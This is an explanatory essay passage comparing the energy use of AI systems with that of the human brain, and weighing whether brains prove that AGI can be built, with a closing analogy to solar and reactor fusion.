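Published figures for the energy used by a chatbot answer differ by two orders of magnitude, mostly because researchers count different parts of the system. Elsworth and colleagues calculate that counting only the active accelerators, as earlier studies did, would have given 0.10 Wh for Gemini's median prompt. Two published measurements for the open model Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters) differ by a factor of six.

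A person's energy use depends just as much on what the estimate includes. The whole body uses about five times as much energy as the brain. Older studies of the United States estimated that growing, processing, transporting and cooking food takes seven to ten units of energy for every unit eaten, which makes a person whose body uses 100 W responsible for up to 1,000 W.

One can change the result a hundredfold by choosing boundaries to suit the argument. The full 0.24 Wh for Gemini would run a brain for 43 seconds, while the 0.10 Wh for the chips would support a person for only about a third of a second if the food system is included. It is more consistent to compare the working chips with the brain (18 seconds) or the data centre with the body (9 seconds). If food production is included, the AI's figure should rise too, because much of the energy used to produce food is fuel, and a power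 station that burns fuel uses two or three units of fuel energy for each unit of electricity.

These comparisons also go out of date quickly. Elsworth and colleagues report that the energy used by the median Gemini prompt fell by a factor of 33 in one year. At the start of that year, it would have been about 8 Wh, as much as a brain uses in 24 minutes, and a person could have written many of the same answers with less energy.

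### Learning and training

A brain running at 20 W for twenty years uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours (MWh). The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because a child's brain uses more energy than an adult's for several years. In 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded to criticism of AI's energy use by pointing out that raising a human takes energy too, including some twenty years of food. A whole body running at 100 W uses about 17.5 MWh over that time.

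Training large AI models takes far more energy. David Patterson and colleagues estimated in 2021 that training GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters, took 1,287 MWh. Meta reported that training the largest version of Llama 3.1 took 30.84 million chip-hours on H100s. At their full power of 700 W, the chips alone would have used about 21,600 MWh. Epoch AI estimated that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 310,000 MWh.

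| Model | Training energy | Number of brains it would run for twenty years |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 1.3 GWh | 370 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 22 GWh, chips only | 6,200 |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 310 GWh | 89,000 |

But a company can copy a trained model onto as many chips as it likes, whereas every child has to learn from the beginning. About four million Americans turn twenty each year. By then, their brains have together used about 14,000 GWh, 45 times the estimate for training Grok 4.

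The training energy per answer depends on how often people use the model. Spread over a hundred billion requests, 310 GWh of training energy is 3.1 Wh per request, much more than a short answer takes. Over a trillion requests it is 0.31 Wh, about the same as a short answer. *Energy-Aware Computing in the Year 2026* (2026), a survey, reports that running models, rather than training them, now accounts for the vast majority of AI's energy use.

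### Whether evolution counts

Some people treat the 3.5 MWh as a bound on the energy needed to train a machine as intelligent as a person. The forum post *Why the technological singularity by AGI may never happen* argued that rising energy requirements could stop AI from improving itself without limit. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a machine that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can.) A commenter replied that the brains of exceptionally intelligent twenty-year-olds have used about 3 MWh, so no physical limit prevents training an equal intelligence with that much energy.

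The reply was that each person starts with a genome of about 700 megabytes, which took millions of years of evolution to produce and encodes much of the brain's design. The twenty years of learning are only the last part of the process, and nobody knows what share of it they make up.

The commenter granted that evolution had probably used many exajoules (10¹⁸ joules each), but called this irrelevant to a physical limit. Once the information exists, copying it takes almost no energy. Writing 700 megabytes at 10⁻²¹ joules per bit would take about 6×10⁻¹² joules.

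They were answering different questions. The 3.5 MWh is an upper bound on the energy that learning requires in a system that already has a brain's initial structure. It puts no bound on the energy needed to find such a structure, and engineers don't have one to copy. The commenter's price of $30 at most assumes electricity at about one cent per kilowatt-hour. At ten cents, the energy would cost about $300, which would still be trivial if anyone knew how to train such a system with it.

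The figures for AI training leave out a similar search for good designs. Epoch AI has estimated that most of the computing OpenAI paid for in 2024 went to research and experiments, not to the final training of the models it released. Still, engineers needn't repeat evolution, because they can abandon a bad design within hours, while natural selection takes generations.

AI models also build on earlier work, since they learn from text that people have already written. Llama 3.1 trained on about 15 trillion tokens, or 11 trillion words. If people had typed all of it at 40 words a minute, their brains would have used roughly 94 GWh, four times the energy of the training run. The figure is rough because much of the text on the internet is copied or generated by programs, but it shows that the energy of a training run leaves out work that the model depends on.

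### Cannell's case that the brain is near the limit

If the brain's 20 W supports 10¹⁴ spike arrivals a second, each arrival uses 2×10⁻¹³ joules, about 70 million times the Landauer limit for one bit. This makes the brain look inefficient, but in 2022 Jacob Cannell, an engineer who writes about AI, argued that the limit is the wrong standard and that the brain is about as efficient as any conventional learning machine could be on the same energy.

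His first reason is that a device can approach the Landauer limit only if it works slowly and tolerates errors. Fast, reliable switching takes about one electronvolt (1.6×10⁻¹⁹ joules), roughly fifty times the limit at body temperature.

Besides switching, a synapse scales a signal by its own strength. Doing this precisely takes many charged particles, because random noise relative to the signal falls only with the square root of their number. 8-bit precision, or one part in 256, takes 256² particles, about 65,000. At one electronvolt each, that is 10⁻¹⁴ joules, only twenty times less than the brain uses per spike arrival.

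Most of the remaining energy goes to sending signals over a distance, which fits Levy and Calvert's estimates for the cortex. A chip has the same problem when its memory is separate from its processors, so Cannell concluded that AI hardware would have to become more like the brain, with memory and computation in the same place. Engineers call such designs neuromorphic.

If he is right that the brain is already near the practical limit, hardware has little room to improve once machines match the brain, and a machine could not become vastly more intelligent simply by moving to better chips. If the brain were instead six orders of magnitude short of that limit, hardware could keep improving by that much after matching it, which Cannell estimated would take perhaps two decades.

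One of several objections to the physics is that the minimum energy depends heavily on precision, and a synapse's strength is probably precise to only a few bits. With five bits, or one part in 32, about 1,000 particles would be enough, and the brain would be using over 1,000 times the minimum.

Physics doesn't require signals to use as much energy as they do in a copper wire or a nerve fibre, either. A wire on a chip uses around 10⁻¹³ joules to carry a bit one millimetre. An optical link that uses 10⁻¹¹ joules to carry a bit 100 metres needs only a thousandth as much per millimetre. This doesn't show how to build a better brain of the same size, because optical transmitters are too large to put at every synapse. A nerve fibre has to move charged atoms across its membrane along its whole length for each spike, which may be the best that a cell in salt water can do.

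Cannell's argument is also about the energy each operation uses. Even if no machine could do a synapse's work with less energy, a different program might do the same task with fewer operations.

### Efficiency and capability

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, praised Cannell's calculations but thought the conclusion didn't follow. He imagined a machine that used ten thousand times as much energy per computation as the mathematician John von Neumann, but was better than him at everything and thought a thousand times faster. He argued that nobody would care about its energy use, because electricity is cheap and the builders would be willing to buy a lot of it.

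Cannell replied that the factor of ten thousand in the example could refer to power or to energy per thought. If a brain uses 10 W, a machine with ten thousand times the power draws 100 kilowatts. If it also thinks a thousand times faster, it uses only ten times as much energy per thought. A machine that uses ten thousand times as much energy per thought would draw 100 megawatts at that speed, and Cannell estimated that its electricity would cost $5,000 an hour.

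He also doubted that graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI, could reach such speeds. A brain-sized network would need about 1,000 of the GPUs of the time, because each had roughly a thousandth of the required memory. Those 1,000 chips could do enough arithmetic to run about 1,000 copies of the network at the speed of a brain. More chips would allow more copies to run, but would not make any copy run faster.

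They disagreed less than it first seemed. Both accepted that a machine would be ruled out if it needed a billion times the brain's energy, but not if it needed a hundred or a thousand times as much. Cannell also thought the main obstacle was a lack of knowledge, since he expected GPUs to be only a few orders of magnitude less efficient than a brain.

Kokotajlo makes the stronger argument, that energy use doesn't measure capability. He compared the staff of SpaceX to an equal number of high-school pupils, who use about as many calories but can't build rockets. Efficiency affects how many machines people can afford to run, and how fast, but not what each machine can do. Cannell pointed out that efficiency matters more for robots. A 2 kilowatt-hour battery could run a 1 kilowatt computer for only two hours, even if the robot's motors used no energy.

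### The price of inefficiency

A machine that uses 10,000 times the brain's power draws 200 kilowatts, which costs $20 an hour at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. This is more than the minimum wage almost everywhere, although a commenter on *Why the technological singularity by AGI may never happen* claimed that it would be less in many countries. To match the US federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour, the electricity would have to cost less than four cents per kilowatt-hour. A machine that uses 1,000 times the brain's power would cost $2 an hour to run at the original price, which is below the minimum wage in most rich countries.

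Hardware costs much more than electricity. Kokotajlo put energy at under 10% of the cost of computing, and current prices give roughly the same share. Industry estimates for building and equipping a one-gigawatt AI data centre range from about $35 billion to $60 billion. Five years of electricity at ten cents per kilowatt-hour adds $4.4 billion, or 7% to 11% of the combined cost. The table spreads the cost of the hardware over five years of constant use.

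| Power relative to a brain | Power | Electricity per hour | Electricity and hardware per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 2 kW | $0.20 | $2 to $3 |
| 1,000 times | 20 kW | $2 | $18 to $29 |
| 10,000 times | 200 kW | $20 | $180 to $290 |

At 10,000 times the brain's power, the machine would be too expensive for most jobs if it worked at a person's speed. If it worked ten times faster, the work a person does in an hour would cost $18 to $29. Cannell's estimate was close to the lowest row of the table. He expected a brain-sized model to need about 1 kilowatt, to cost $2,000 a year for power and cooling, and to rent for about $20,000 a year, or $2.30 an hour, on data-centre chips.

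### Dettmers and Fu on the limits of hardware

Hardware can also become a limit if chips stop improving. In December 2025 Dettmers, who had published his high estimate of the brain's computation ten years earlier, published the essay *Why AGI Will Not Happen*. Like Cannell, he began from the energy and time it takes to move data. Smaller transistors reduce the energy and time needed for arithmetic, but the data still has to travel from memory, and larger memories are slower because they are further away. He wrote that a chip with 10¹⁹ FLOP/s would be easy to make but useless, because no memory could supply it with data fast enough.

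He then argued that steady progress in any field requires exponentially growing resources, which was possible in AI as long as GPUs kept improving. In his account, GPU performance for the price peaked around 2018, and later gains came from features that designers can add only once, such as faster memory and arithmetic with 16-bit, then 8-bit, then 4-bit numbers. He expected improvements in how chips work together in a rack to run out in 2026 or 2027, and the growth of AI models to last one or two more years.

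Dettmers applied the same reasoning to people. A pregnant woman has to feed two brains, and he argued that her gut couldn't supply enough energy if brains were any larger. Even if he is right, this limit comes from digestion and wouldn't apply to a machine connected to the electricity grid.

Dan Fu, who leads work on low-level GPU software at the cloud company Together AI, published a reply within days. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), Fu argued that the best training runs often use only about 20% of the arithmetic their chips could do, and that running a finished model often uses less than 10%. He added that the models of the time had been trained on older hardware, so the effect of the newest and largest clusters was not yet visible.

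At 20% utilization, perfect software would make training at most five times faster. Reaching 50%, which engineers consider very good, would make it 2.5 times faster. Part of the shortfall also supports Dettmers's argument, because processors often sit idle while waiting for data. Other causes have nothing to do with physics. Palazzolo reports in *XAI Shows How Hard It Is to Use a Lot of GPUs* that research teams use their chips in bursts and leave many idle while they study the results.

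The chips' specifications mostly support Dettmers's view. An H100, from 2022, does about 2×10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 8-bit numbers and uses 1.3 kilowatts, including its share of the server's power. A B300, now common in new data centres, does 5×10¹⁵ and uses 2.2 kilowatts, which is only about 1.5 times as much arithmetic per watt. The B300 is much faster with 4-bit numbers, but Dettmers counts that among the gains that designers can't repeat.

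Dettmers's conclusion about AI doesn't follow from his point about chips, though. Google's 33-fold saving in one year was far larger than better chips could explain, so most of it must have come from smaller or better-designed models, better software and fuller use of the machines. *My Journey Towards Coding Agents* (2026) describes how Dettmers himself raised a small model's score on a test of fixing software bugs from 0% to 24% without a larger model or better chips, mostly by correcting the way it called its tools.

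Results from 2026 also count against his suggestion that AI might already have reached a plateau. Claude Mythos Preview's 16-hour software tasks and GPT-6 Astra's 97.6% on research-level mathematics came after he wrote. These results don't refute his definition of AGI, which includes physical work, or his forecast that growth will stop by about 2027.

Some evidence suggests that increasing a model's size alone brings diminishing returns. Lockwood (2026) reports in *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all* that OpenAI released a very large model in February 2025, announced its withdrawal two months later and shut it down in July. Later gains came after developers put more effort into other methods, such as training models to reason through a problem before answering.

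When the two men debated in January 2026, they agreed more than before about what AI is good for. In The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), both recommended giving agents more of the work, and Fu said agents could already help write GPU code, which he considered one of the hardest tasks in programming. They still disagreed about how much faster the hardware could get.

Developers can also keep adding chips, at least for a while. A comment in *mp s shortform*, a forum thread, estimates that the computation used for the largest models can still grow 100 to 400 times by 2029 to 2031. If a training run like Grok 4's grew a hundredfold with no gain in efficiency, it would use 31,000 GWh, about 0.7% of a year's US electricity. Over three months, that would average 14 GW, fourteen times the capacity of the New Carlisle data centre. Such growth is physically possible, but without more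 efficient chips or software, it would depend on how quickly people can build power stations.

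## The argument from a natural example to a buildable device

All of these estimates of energy and cost assume that someone can build a thinking machine. Many people defend that assumption by pointing to the brain. It thinks and it consists of ordinary matter, so, they argue, engineers can make something else that thinks. Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. Brains are generally intelligent.
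2. Brains are physical systems, so general intelligence is physically possible.
3. A different, manufactured system can do the same.
4. People can find out how to make such a system, and make it.
5. They can do so within a stated time and at a stated cost.

A brain is a direct example of only the first two steps, because nobody designed or manufactured it, and evolution had no deadline or budget. Anyone who uses the brain to support a forecast therefore needs other evidence for the remaining three, and proponents differ in how much they offer.

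### How far proponents take the argument

In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (2026), an interview by James Manyika, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called the brain "the only existence proof that we know of so far" that general intelligence is possible. This claim assumes only that brains are intelligent and physical. He said it was an open empirical question whether larger versions of today's models would be enough, and that he wouldn't be surprised if a few more breakthroughs were necessary.

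His forecasts don't come from the brain either, since they changed between two interviews while the brain stayed the same. Early in 2026, heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO* reported that he expected AGI in five to ten years at the earliest. In a Stanford conversation that McDowell (2026) published in June, he predicted it for about 2030, give or take a year, and mentioned how useful AI agents had become in people's work that year.

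In a 2012 essay on the Oxford Martin School's website, the Oxford physicist David Deutsch used physics to argue that AGI must be possible because computation is universal. Given enough time and memory, a program on a general-purpose computer can emulate whatever physical objects do, in as much detail as anyone likes. But the resources required may be far more than anyone can supply. Simulating a human brain's ion channels by Blue Brain's methods would take about 8×10¹³ W, and simulating its atoms would take much more.

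Deutsch thought the universality of computation meant that AGI could be built, but not that building it would be easy. In the same essay he wrote that the field had made no progress in six decades, and that nobody was close to knowing what brains do that gives them their abilities. He still thought a single idea might be all that was missing, because the DNA of people and chimpanzees differs so little. A summary of a talk he gave for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence describes AGI as inevitable but very hard, with no sign that it is imminent.

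In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers defends the first four premises and part of the fifth, giving a generous deadline but no cost. He argues that the brain is a machine, that people will be able to emulate it within centuries, and that the emulation would be an AI of at least human level. He puts the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one half, but says he would be surprised to see it within thirty years.

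Several critics of AI reject one of these steps. John Lucas, Roger Penrose and Hubert Dreyfus argued in different ways that human thought goes beyond what a computer can do. Chalmers replied that the machine doesn't have to be an ordinary computer. If Penrose is right that the brain relies on unusual quantum processes, engineers could try to build a device that uses them too. John Searle and Ned Block argued that even a perfect emulation might have no mind. Chalmers set this aside by measuring intelligence only by behaviour, and a functional match is judged the same way.

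Hans Moravec, who estimated the brain's computation from the retina, made the strongest form of this argument. In 1976 he wrote that natural examples of intelligence "should give us great confidence that we can achieve the same in short order" (quoted in Shulman and Bostrom, *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, 2012). That was fifty years ago. The brain was good evidence that intelligence is possible, but it was not evidence of how long engineers would need to build it.

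### The double pendulum

Critics of the existence proof often accept that brains are physical but deny that this shows anything about computers. They argue that a thing's existence doesn't prove that a computer could simulate it perfectly. They point out that this inference fails even for a double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from the end of another, which is far simpler than a brain.

A double pendulum is chaotic, so tiny differences in how it starts soon lead to completely different motion. Suppose errors grow tenfold every second and we know the starting angle to within a millionth of a degree. After six seconds the prediction is off by about a degree, and by eight seconds it is useless. Measuring the starting angle a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by only three seconds.

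This rules out exact prediction, but a functional match doesn't need it. The motions of two double pendulums from the same factory also diverge within seconds, yet either pendulum can replace the other in a classroom demonstration. A program can reproduce the kind of motion, including how fast the arms swing and how often the lower one flips over, even though it can't predict where a particular pendulum will be in a minute. Weather models can similarly produce realistic storms and seasons without being able to predict whether it will rain on a given afternoon three months from now.

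A machine that does a programmer's job likewise doesn't need to predict what a particular programmer would type. The same person might write different programs on two days, and both might work. With this in mind, Chalmers defined emulation as copying a brain's internal processes closely enough to reproduce approximate patterns of behaviour.

Even if thinking depends on chaos, a computer that rounds its numbers might still be able to think, since a simulated double pendulum is very sensitive to how it starts despite the rounding. To show that rounding prevents thinking, a critic would need an example of a mental task that a brain can do only because its voltages follow one exact path. That would be surprising, since brains are noisy and people still solve the same problem reliably on different days.

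The critics are right that simulating something isn't always a substitute for having it. A simulated star gives off no light, and a simulated stomach digests no food. William Rapaport, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, argues that a simulation can be the real thing when its product is information. A simulated calculator, for example, gives a real sum. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2024), he wrote that emulating cognition can produce real cognition. A simulated brain could therefore write real software, but it would need a robot to do physical work such as carrying bricks.

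The critics are also right that brains are examples only of human intelligence. People who worry about AI, or hope for it, are often thinking of a machine far more intelligent than a person, and nature contains no known example of such intelligence. Chalmers used separate premises for the step beyond human-level AI. He expected that whatever method produced human-level AI could be improved to produce something better, except for brain emulation, because copying a brain more accurately doesn't make it more intelligent.

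### Landgrebe and Smith's claim of impossibility

A more ambitious attack on the step from brains to computers comes from Jobst Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, and Barry Smith, a philosopher at Buffalo. Landgrebe and Smith (2022), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, claim that AGI is impossible for mathematical reasons. They argue that:

- human intelligence is an ability of a complex system, the brain and nervous system
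- nobody can model such a system mathematically well enough to run it on a computer
- emulating that system in software is the only way to engineer human-level intelligence.

They define a complex system as one that resists the usual methods of prediction. Its behaviour depends on more than the last step or two of its history, and averaging over time or space loses important information. Data from its past are therefore a poor guide to its future, and a model's errors grow exponentially. One of their simplest examples is turbulence, the irregular swirling of a fast-moving fluid. They compare building an AGI to building a perpetual motion machine.

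In the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022), Smith said that overcoming these barriers would require a mathematical revolution "of greater significance than the invention of the calculus". The book's second edition (2025) has the same core argument.

Rapaport's main reply is that the book shows only that nobody knows how to model the brain, not that nobody ever could. The book repeatedly says that no known type of mathematics will work. This leaves room for new types, and its authors expect mathematicians to discover some. They say that a big enough discovery is impossible, but the evidence they cite is the opinions of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg.

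Landgrebe and Smith mention the halting problem, which does have a proof of impossibility. The problem is to write a program that can tell whether any given program will eventually stop. Alan Turing's work in 1936 led to a proof that no such program can exist. If one did, someone could use it to write a second program that stops exactly when the first predicts it won't, which is a contradiction. Rapaport points out that their book has no comparable proof about the brain. The comparison with perpetual motion fails for a similar reason, because no known law rules out AGI in the way that well-tested laws of physics rule out perpetual motion.

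Rapaport also rejects the claim that emulation is the only way. He distinguishes copying a person's thinking step by step from getting similar results by any method. Most AI researchers want the results, and there is no single human brain to copy anyway, since people differ. A machine would only have to perform somewhere within the human range.

People drive without a mathematical proof that they will do it reliably. They act on incomplete and partly wrong ideas of the world, and Rapaport argues that they have to, because nobody could act while attending to every detail. Landgrebe and Smith write that self-driving cars need the kind of reliability that such a proof gives, and that inexact predictions aren't good enough for a machine that replaces people in complex natural environments. But engineers built steam engines, which Landgrebe and Smith count among the systems that can't be fully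 analysed mathematically.

DeepMind's AlphaFold is a good example of getting a result without modelling the whole process, because it predicts a protein's shape without following every atom as the protein folds. A protein is a long chain, and an average one could in principle fold into about 10³⁰⁰ shapes. Hassabis told Manyika that AlphaFold learned from about 150,000 shapes that biologists had already measured, and can now predict a new one in seconds. The predictions are approximate but good enough for practical use. A protein is much simpler than a brain, though, and Hassabis says that modelling even a single cell would need much better methods.

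Landgrebe and Smith's claims about language are easier to test. They wrote that nobody could even begin to collect the data needed to train a neural network to respond appropriately in any given conversation taken as a whole. Chatbots released since then hold long conversations on almost any subject, although they still make mistakes. Landgrebe and Smith also consider mastery of language both necessary and sufficient for AGI, so whether chatbots meet their standard for AGI depends on how good a conversation has to be. The second edition of their book still has a chapter arguing that machines will not master human language.

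None of this makes AGI easy to build, and Rapaport doesn't claim otherwise. He wrote in 2024 that language models only appear to understand, because they lack real abilities to remember, plan and revise their beliefs. He thinks they will need other methods as well. But he argues that nobody has shown any of these abilities to be beyond computation.

### A copied brain, a grown brain and a star

Even if a computer could do everything a brain does, people would still have to find the right program and build the machine. The more the device differs from the natural example, the less evidence the example provides about whether people can do this, as three imaginary projects show.

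If brains are physical, an atom-by-atom copy of a working brain would almost certainly think, because it would have the same parts in the same arrangement. The only doubt is whether anyone could make it. A 1.4 kg brain contains about 1.4×10²⁶ atoms, so a machine that placed a billion atoms every second would take about 4.4 billion years, nearly the age of the Earth. It would also need a record of where each atom goes and some way to stop the unfinished brain from decaying.

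Growing a brain in a vat would avoid most of this work, because human cells already contain the instructions and the chemistry for growth. Laboratories can grow pea-sized pieces of brain tissue from stem cells, but these have no proper blood supply, so the middle of a larger piece would die. A natural brain also develops inside a body, with hormones, senses and years of experience, so its existence doesn't prove that a brain would develop normally without them. Biologists would have to learn which of these conditions matter and how to supply them.

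People already produce human-level intelligence by having children, which Chalmers calls the standard method. This takes nine months of pregnancy and a long education, and parents don't need to know how a brain works. It is strong evidence about what cells can do, but it barely helps an engineer write software.

An exact copy of the Sun would shine, but building one would take 330,000 times the mass of the Earth. A power station's gravity is far too weak to hold hot gas together, so a fusion reactor has to confine the gas in some other way. The Sun shows that fusion is possible, but not that it can be done with another method of confinement.

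A computer differs from a brain in both its materials and its mechanism. The materials look promising, since chips already on sale reach 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, Carlsmith's best guess for a brain. The mechanism is less certain, because nobody knows which details of a neuron a program has to reproduce, or whether it could do without neurons. Someone also has to find the program, and the existence of brains is little evidence of how long that should take.

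### What evolution says about the search

Some proponents try to estimate the difficulty of the search from evolution. They argue that natural selection produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan, should manage it much faster. Chalmers gave a version of this argument, and others say that evolution's success puts an upper limit on how hard the problem can be.

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom found a gap in this reasoning. Suppose intelligence is so hard to evolve that it appears on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life. The people on that planet would still see that evolution had produced them. Everyone who asks how hard it is for intelligence to evolve lives on a planet where it did, so we can't tell from evolution's success here alone whether it was easy or extremely lucky.

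How much this weakens the argument depends on an unresolved dispute about how to reason from one's own existence. Under one common set of assumptions, our existence favours the view that intelligence evolves easily. Under others, the evidence has to come from the details of evolution, such as its timing and whether similar abilities evolved more than once. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that the evolutionary record rules out many, but not all, of the ways intelligence might have been extremely hard to evolve. They thought the record should still make people somewhat more confident that human-level AI is feasible.

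They also calculated what it would take to repeat the search on a computer. They estimated that about 10²⁵ neurons are alive at any time, mostly in insects and other small animals. Simulating a billion years of evolution in one year means running all of them a billion times faster than real time:

10²⁵ neurons × 10⁹ × 1 to 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per neuron = 10³⁴ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s

Shulman and Bostrom give the lower end as 10³¹, but their figures for each neuron imply 10³⁴. LineShine, at 2.2×10¹⁸ FLOP/s, is more than fifteen orders of magnitude below 10³⁴.

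Engineers could avoid much of this work, because most natural selection has nothing to do with intelligence, and a computer that runs on electricity does not need to evolve digestion or an immune system. Shulman and Bostrom said that the savings might be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and that they had no good way to tell which. Cutting 25 orders of magnitude from the low estimate would leave 10⁹ FLOP/s, which any phone can supply, while cutting 5 from the high estimate would leave 10³⁹, which nobody can supply. The result depends almost entirely on how much better engineers are at searching than evolution, which is what proponents wanted to learn from evolution.

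Shulman and Bostrom make the same point about arguments that don't involve repeating evolution. To conclude that engineers will soon solve a problem that evolution solved, one has to assume that engineers are good at this kind of problem, and the evidence for that has to come from what engineers have already done. If someone is confident enough in the engineers, evolution adds nothing to the case, because such engineers could solve problems that evolution never did.

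### Devices with no natural example

Engineers have often built things that have no counterpart in nature, such as systems that communicate by radio. Lightning and stars give off radio waves, but nothing in nature is known to use radio waves to send messages.

The evidence that radio was possible came from theory and experiment. James Clerk Maxwell's equations, published in the 1860s, implied that electric and magnetic waves could travel through space. Heinrich Hertz produced and detected such waves in his laboratory in the late 1880s, and in 1901 Guglielmo Marconi reported receiving a signal across the Atlantic. Many physicists had expected the waves to travel in straight lines and miss the far shore because of the Earth's curve. They didn't yet know that a layer of the upper atmosphere reflects radio waves back to the ground.

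Someone in 1850 who looked for a natural radio and found none would have learned nothing about whether people could build one. At most, the lack of an example suggests that living things had no easy way to evolve one, or no use for it. Similarly, no mind more intelligent than any person has evolved on Earth, but this doesn't show that a machine with such a mind is impossible, or that one is coming.

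### How much a proof of possibility changes the odds

An existence proof changes a forecast only as much as it removes real doubt about whether the thing is possible. Suppose we think there is a 95% chance that a certain machine is physically possible, and that if it is, there is a 20% chance that someone will build it within twenty years. The overall chance is:

0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19, or 19%

Now suppose that someone proves the machine is possible, without showing how to build it. The 95% becomes 100%, and the chance of success rises from 19% to 20%. That is an increase of about a twentieth. The same proof would matter much more to someone who had seriously doubted that the machine was possible:

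| Chance of physical possibility before the proof | Chance of success in twenty years, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 20% |
| 50% | 10% | 20% |
| 95% | 19% | 20% |

Evidence about methods can have a larger effect. The 20% might be the product of an 80% chance that people can ever work out how to build the machine and a 25% chance that, if they can, they will do it within twenty years. If a new result raised the 25% to 50%, the overall chance would double from 19% to 38%, with physical possibility still at 95%. Failures mostly affect the same numbers. For example, decades of missed predictions about AI suggest slower progress but are hardly evidence that a thinking machine would break the laws of nature.

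The example assumes that the proof gives no information about how to build the machine. A working prototype would prove that the machine is possible and show a way to make it, so every number would rise. A brain falls between a bare proof and a prototype because it gives engineers some ideas about design. For example, early artificial neural networks were based on an idea taken from the brain, that of many simple units joined by connections of different strengths.

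Everyone who estimates these chances knows that brains exist, so the 95% should already take this into account. Mentioning the brain again adds no new evidence. It can help only someone who had overlooked it, such as a person who says that no physical object could ever think.

### Working machines as evidence

Once a machine has done a task, the brain is no longer needed as evidence that a machine can do it. Claude Mythos Preview's results on 16-hour software tasks show that a manufactured system can do such work and that people had found a way to build one by the date of those results. The company's bills would show what it cost. The same is true of GPT-6 Astra and the research-level mathematics problems it solved. These systems are direct evidence for the last three of the five premises, which a brain could not support, at least for the tasks they have done.

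Machines' success at software and mathematics leaves open whether they can do everything else that people can. Inferring general intelligence from that success again means reasoning from an example to something different, though the gap is smaller than the one between a brain and a chip. The next machine will probably use similar hardware and training methods, so past progress is better evidence of what it will do than a brain is.

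People disagree about how much of the gap remains partly because they define general intelligence differently. Hassabis's definition requires all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. In his interview with Manyika, he said that AI systems weren't yet close, because they lacked true creativity and consistency. They could solve very hard mathematics problems but still fail at elementary ones when the wording changed. He proposed training a system only on what people knew by 1910 and testing whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He said that AI systems clearly couldn't do this yet.

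He also considers learning almost a defining feature of AGI. In an interview with Big Technology, he said "general" means being able to learn new knowledge in any field. His interviewer objected that the underlying models don't keep learning after training. They can look things up and work things out during a task, but employers expect a new hire to get better at the job over the following months.

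Deutsch uses a different standard, the ability to create new explanations, which he considers the defining ability of people. The summary of his talk includes the claim that progress in AI is not progress in AGI. If he is right, a system could pass every test of software and mathematics without getting any closer to AGI. But research-level mathematics often requires new ideas, so he needs a way to distinguish a machine that creates an explanation from one that only appears to.

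Someone who cares about jobs or scientific results may not need to settle what counts as general intelligence. A company that wants software can test whether a machine writes it well enough and compare the price with a programmer's wage. The definition matters more for forecasts about work that no machine has done yet. On Hassabis's definition, the brain is still useful for those forecasts, because its abilities can be listed and machines tested against them.

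## Fusion: what the Sun's existence settled and what it did not

In 1920 the British astronomer Arthur Eddington proposed that the Sun shines by turning hydrogen into helium. If the stars run on this energy, he said, the dream of controlling it on Earth was "a little nearer to fulfilment". Physicists have since worked out how fusion powers the Sun and have released fusion energy on Earth, but nobody sells electricity from fusion reactors. Fusion is a useful test of what a natural example proves about what can be built, because nobody doubts that the Sun runs on fusion and the physics is well known.

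### How the Sun does it

The Sun builds each helium nucleus from four protons, the nuclei of ordinary hydrogen. In the first step, two protons fuse into deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen whose nucleus has one proton and one neutron. Protons repel each other, so they rarely get close enough to fuse. Even then, one of them must turn into a neutron at that moment, which almost never happens. On average, a proton at the Sun's centre goes several billion years before this step occurs. The deuterium then fuses with another proton within seconds.

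Gravity makes up for the slow start. The weight of the outer layers squeezes the centre to about 240 billion times the pressure of the Earth's atmosphere, which packs an enormous number of protons together. These layers also trap heat. If fusion stopped, the Sun would have enough heat to keep shining at its present rate for over 20 million years.

A power station can't copy the Sun. The Sun's centre produces 280 W per cubic metre, so a gigawatt of heat would require a cube of gas 150 metres on a side. The gas would weigh over 500 million tonnes, and no wall or magnet could withstand its pressure.

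### A different fuel at a higher temperature

Most reactor designs fuse deuterium with tritium, an even heavier form of hydrogen with two neutrons. These nuclei already contain the neutrons that helium needs, so fusing them skips the Sun's slow first step. The table compares the Sun's centre with the design of ITER, an international reactor under construction in France. ITER is a tokamak, a ring-shaped chamber in which magnets hold plasma away from the walls. Plasma is a gas so hot that electrons have separated from their nuclei.

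| | Sun's centre | ITER's design |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel | Ordinary hydrogen | Deuterium and tritium |
| Temperature | 16 million °C | 150 million °C |
| Fuel nuclei per cubic metre | 3×10³¹ | 10²⁰ |
| Reaction rate r (m³ per second) | 1.6×10⁻⁴⁹ | 2×10⁻²² |
| Fusion power per cubic metre | 280 W | 600,000 W |
| How long heat stays in | Over 20 million years (whole star) | About 4 seconds |

The rate r measures how readily two nuclei fuse at a given temperature. Multiplying it by the number of possible pairs gives the number of fusions per second in each cubic metre:

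- Sun's centre: ½ × (3×10³¹)² × 1.6×10⁻⁴⁹ = 7×10¹³
- ITER: ¼ × (10²⁰)² × 2×10⁻²² = 5×10¹⁷

ITER's rate r is about 10²⁷ times the Sun's. Most of that difference comes from the fuel, because deuterium and tritium would fuse about 10²³ times as readily as protons even at the Sun's temperature. ITER's higher temperature contributes a factor of several thousand.

ITER's 830 cubic metres of plasma would produce one fusion reaction about every 17 days if it were ordinary hydrogen at the Sun's temperature. Heating the hydrogen to 150 million degrees would raise the rate to about one an hour.

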